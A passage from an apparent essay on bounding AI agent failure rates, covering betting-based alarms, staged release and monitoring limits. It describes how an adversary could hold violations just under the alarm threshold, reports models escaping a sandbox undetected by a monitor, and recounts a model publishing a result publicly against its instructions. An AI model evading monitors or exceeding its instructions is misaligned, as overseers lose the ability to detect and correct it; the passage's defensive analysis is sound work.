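| 1 | 5.9/n | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 8.4/n | 6.3/n |

Being able to check the bound at any time makes it 11% to 34% higher here, a modest increase. The bound still assumes a stable rate. If the rate changes, a stake of 20 rules out only that the rate was at least q in *every* run so far. The next run could be much riskier, so a developer also needs the alarm.

### A monitor that can end the deployment

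An adversary could exploit the alarm in the example. The monitor bets on a rate of 10%, so its stake tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 4%. An adversary that kept the rate at 3%, three times the permitted level, could often continue indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

Singh closes this gap by dividing the stake among many bets on rates from just above the reference rate up to almost 1. Whatever rate the adversary chooses, one of the bets is close to it. Deployment ends permanently when the combined stake reaches 1/α. Singh proves that the number of failures above the reference level grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, even if the adversary can see the monitor's stake. With a reference rate of 22.5% and 100 tasks, the best possible adversary causes 13.7 excess failures against this monitor and 35.2 against one that makes a single bet.

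The proof is much less useful for rare failures, because Singh's general formula is too loose at such low rates. With a reference rate of one in a million and a million runs, the formula allows about 350,000 excess failures, which is no protection. The monitor itself would react far sooner, since three failures in the first 20,000 runs would trigger it.

Singh also ran the monitor live in the simulated bank, against an adversary that knew the rule and could see the current stake. The experiment consisted of 48 matched deployments with 24 task opportunities each.

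| Monitor | Violations per 24 task opportunities |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Single bet | 4.71 |
| Combined bets | 3.81 |

The combined monitor cut violations by 68% and ended 45 of the 48 deployments early. It raised no alarms in 48 deployments without interference, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 6%.

However, the agent carried out an average of only 12.21 tasks instead of 24. About 5.9 of the 8.2 prevented violations were prevented because the agent did fewer tasks. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced 6.1 violations instead of 12. The other 2.3 were prevented by a lower violation rate in the tasks that did run, perhaps because the adversary held back to avoid an alarm. A business that depended on the agent would have lost half of the agent's work, but only in deployments that were under attack.

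All of this requires a trustworthy record of failures, and that is becoming harder to get. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, researchers told models to get out while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out.)

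The monitor therefore caught at most 55% of the successful escapes. A developer relying on such a monitor would have to multiply the number of failures it detected by at least 1.8 to estimate the true number. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

If checking every run thoroughly is too expensive, the developer can check a random sample, as long as neither the agent nor an adversary can tell which runs are in it. The failure rate in the sample then estimates the rate in all runs, because neither can wait for a time when runs go unchecked. But sampling provides less data. When Singh applied random selection to two existing robot records, it left 19 and 21 usable trials, too few to reach a decision about either.

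### A staged release

A developer can combine the bound and the alarm by releasing an agent gradually, increasing exposure only as the bound falls. One possible rule is to size each stage so that it would produce one failure on average if the true rate equalled the current bound. After n runs with no failures, the anytime-valid bound is 3.3/n, so the next stage can have 0.3n runs.

Suppose staff have used the agent for 1,000 closely watched runs on their own work, all of them clean.

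| Runs so far, all clean | Bound on the failure rate | Runs allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 300,000 | 300,000 |

Total exposure grows by 30% at each stage, so it takes 31 stages to lower the bound to one in a million. At one stage a week, that is about seven months. A developer willing to risk 3.3 expected failures per stage could double the exposure each time and finish in 12 weeks.

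If a failure occurs just as the total reaches 100,000 runs, the bound rises from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 17,000, and the next stage shrinks to 17,000 runs. The agent would need another 77,000 runs without a failure to return to the earlier bound. This assumes the developer does not change the agent after the failure.

The strongest argument for releasing an agent in stages is that it limits how many failures happen before anyone notices. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, releasing the agent for all 3.3 million runs at once would produce about 330 failures. In a staged release, the first failure has a 95% chance of coming within 30,000 runs, less than 1% of the way through. A staged release also provides evidence from real tasks, which OpenAI says test conditions will never perfectly match.

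A staged release does not protect against an adversary that waits for the last stage, when exposure is greatest. The alarm therefore has to stay on after the release is complete, and the response has to be quick. If a fleet starts 20,000 runs an hour and an adversary raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, about 20 runs will fail during a response that takes one hour.

Early stages also tend to involve careful users and low-risk tasks. This is a good way to limit harm, but applying the results to the next stage again requires the transport assumption. Ten thousand clean runs on internal documents are weak evidence about an agent with access to customers' bank accounts. Each new kind of task or permission should start with its own small stage and its own count.

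### When the first failure costs too much

In a staged release, developers learn from failures as they occur, so it is a poor plan if a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of any failure during the first stage of 300 runs. The failure rate then has to be below about 1 in 300,000. Showing that with the same bound takes about a million clean runs before the first stage begins, and staging was meant to avoid a test of that size.

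Monitoring has the same limit. Singh's guarantee counts all failures equally and does not cover irreversible events that happen before the alarm. Even a small failure may be impossible to undo. During OpenAI's limited internal use, the model published a result on a public site although it had been instructed to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it. The harm was slight, but a quick withdrawal would have helped just as little if the model had posted stolen credentials or a dangerous file.

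The developer can reduce this risk by pausing the release at the first boundary violation of any kind. If 1 violation in 50 turns into a containment failure, there is a 98% chance that the first violation has no effect outside the environment. This requires a monitor that detects minor violations, and it works only if serious failures usually come after minor ones. For example, an agent that mistakes a real company for part of its exercise may break containment without committing any earlier violation.
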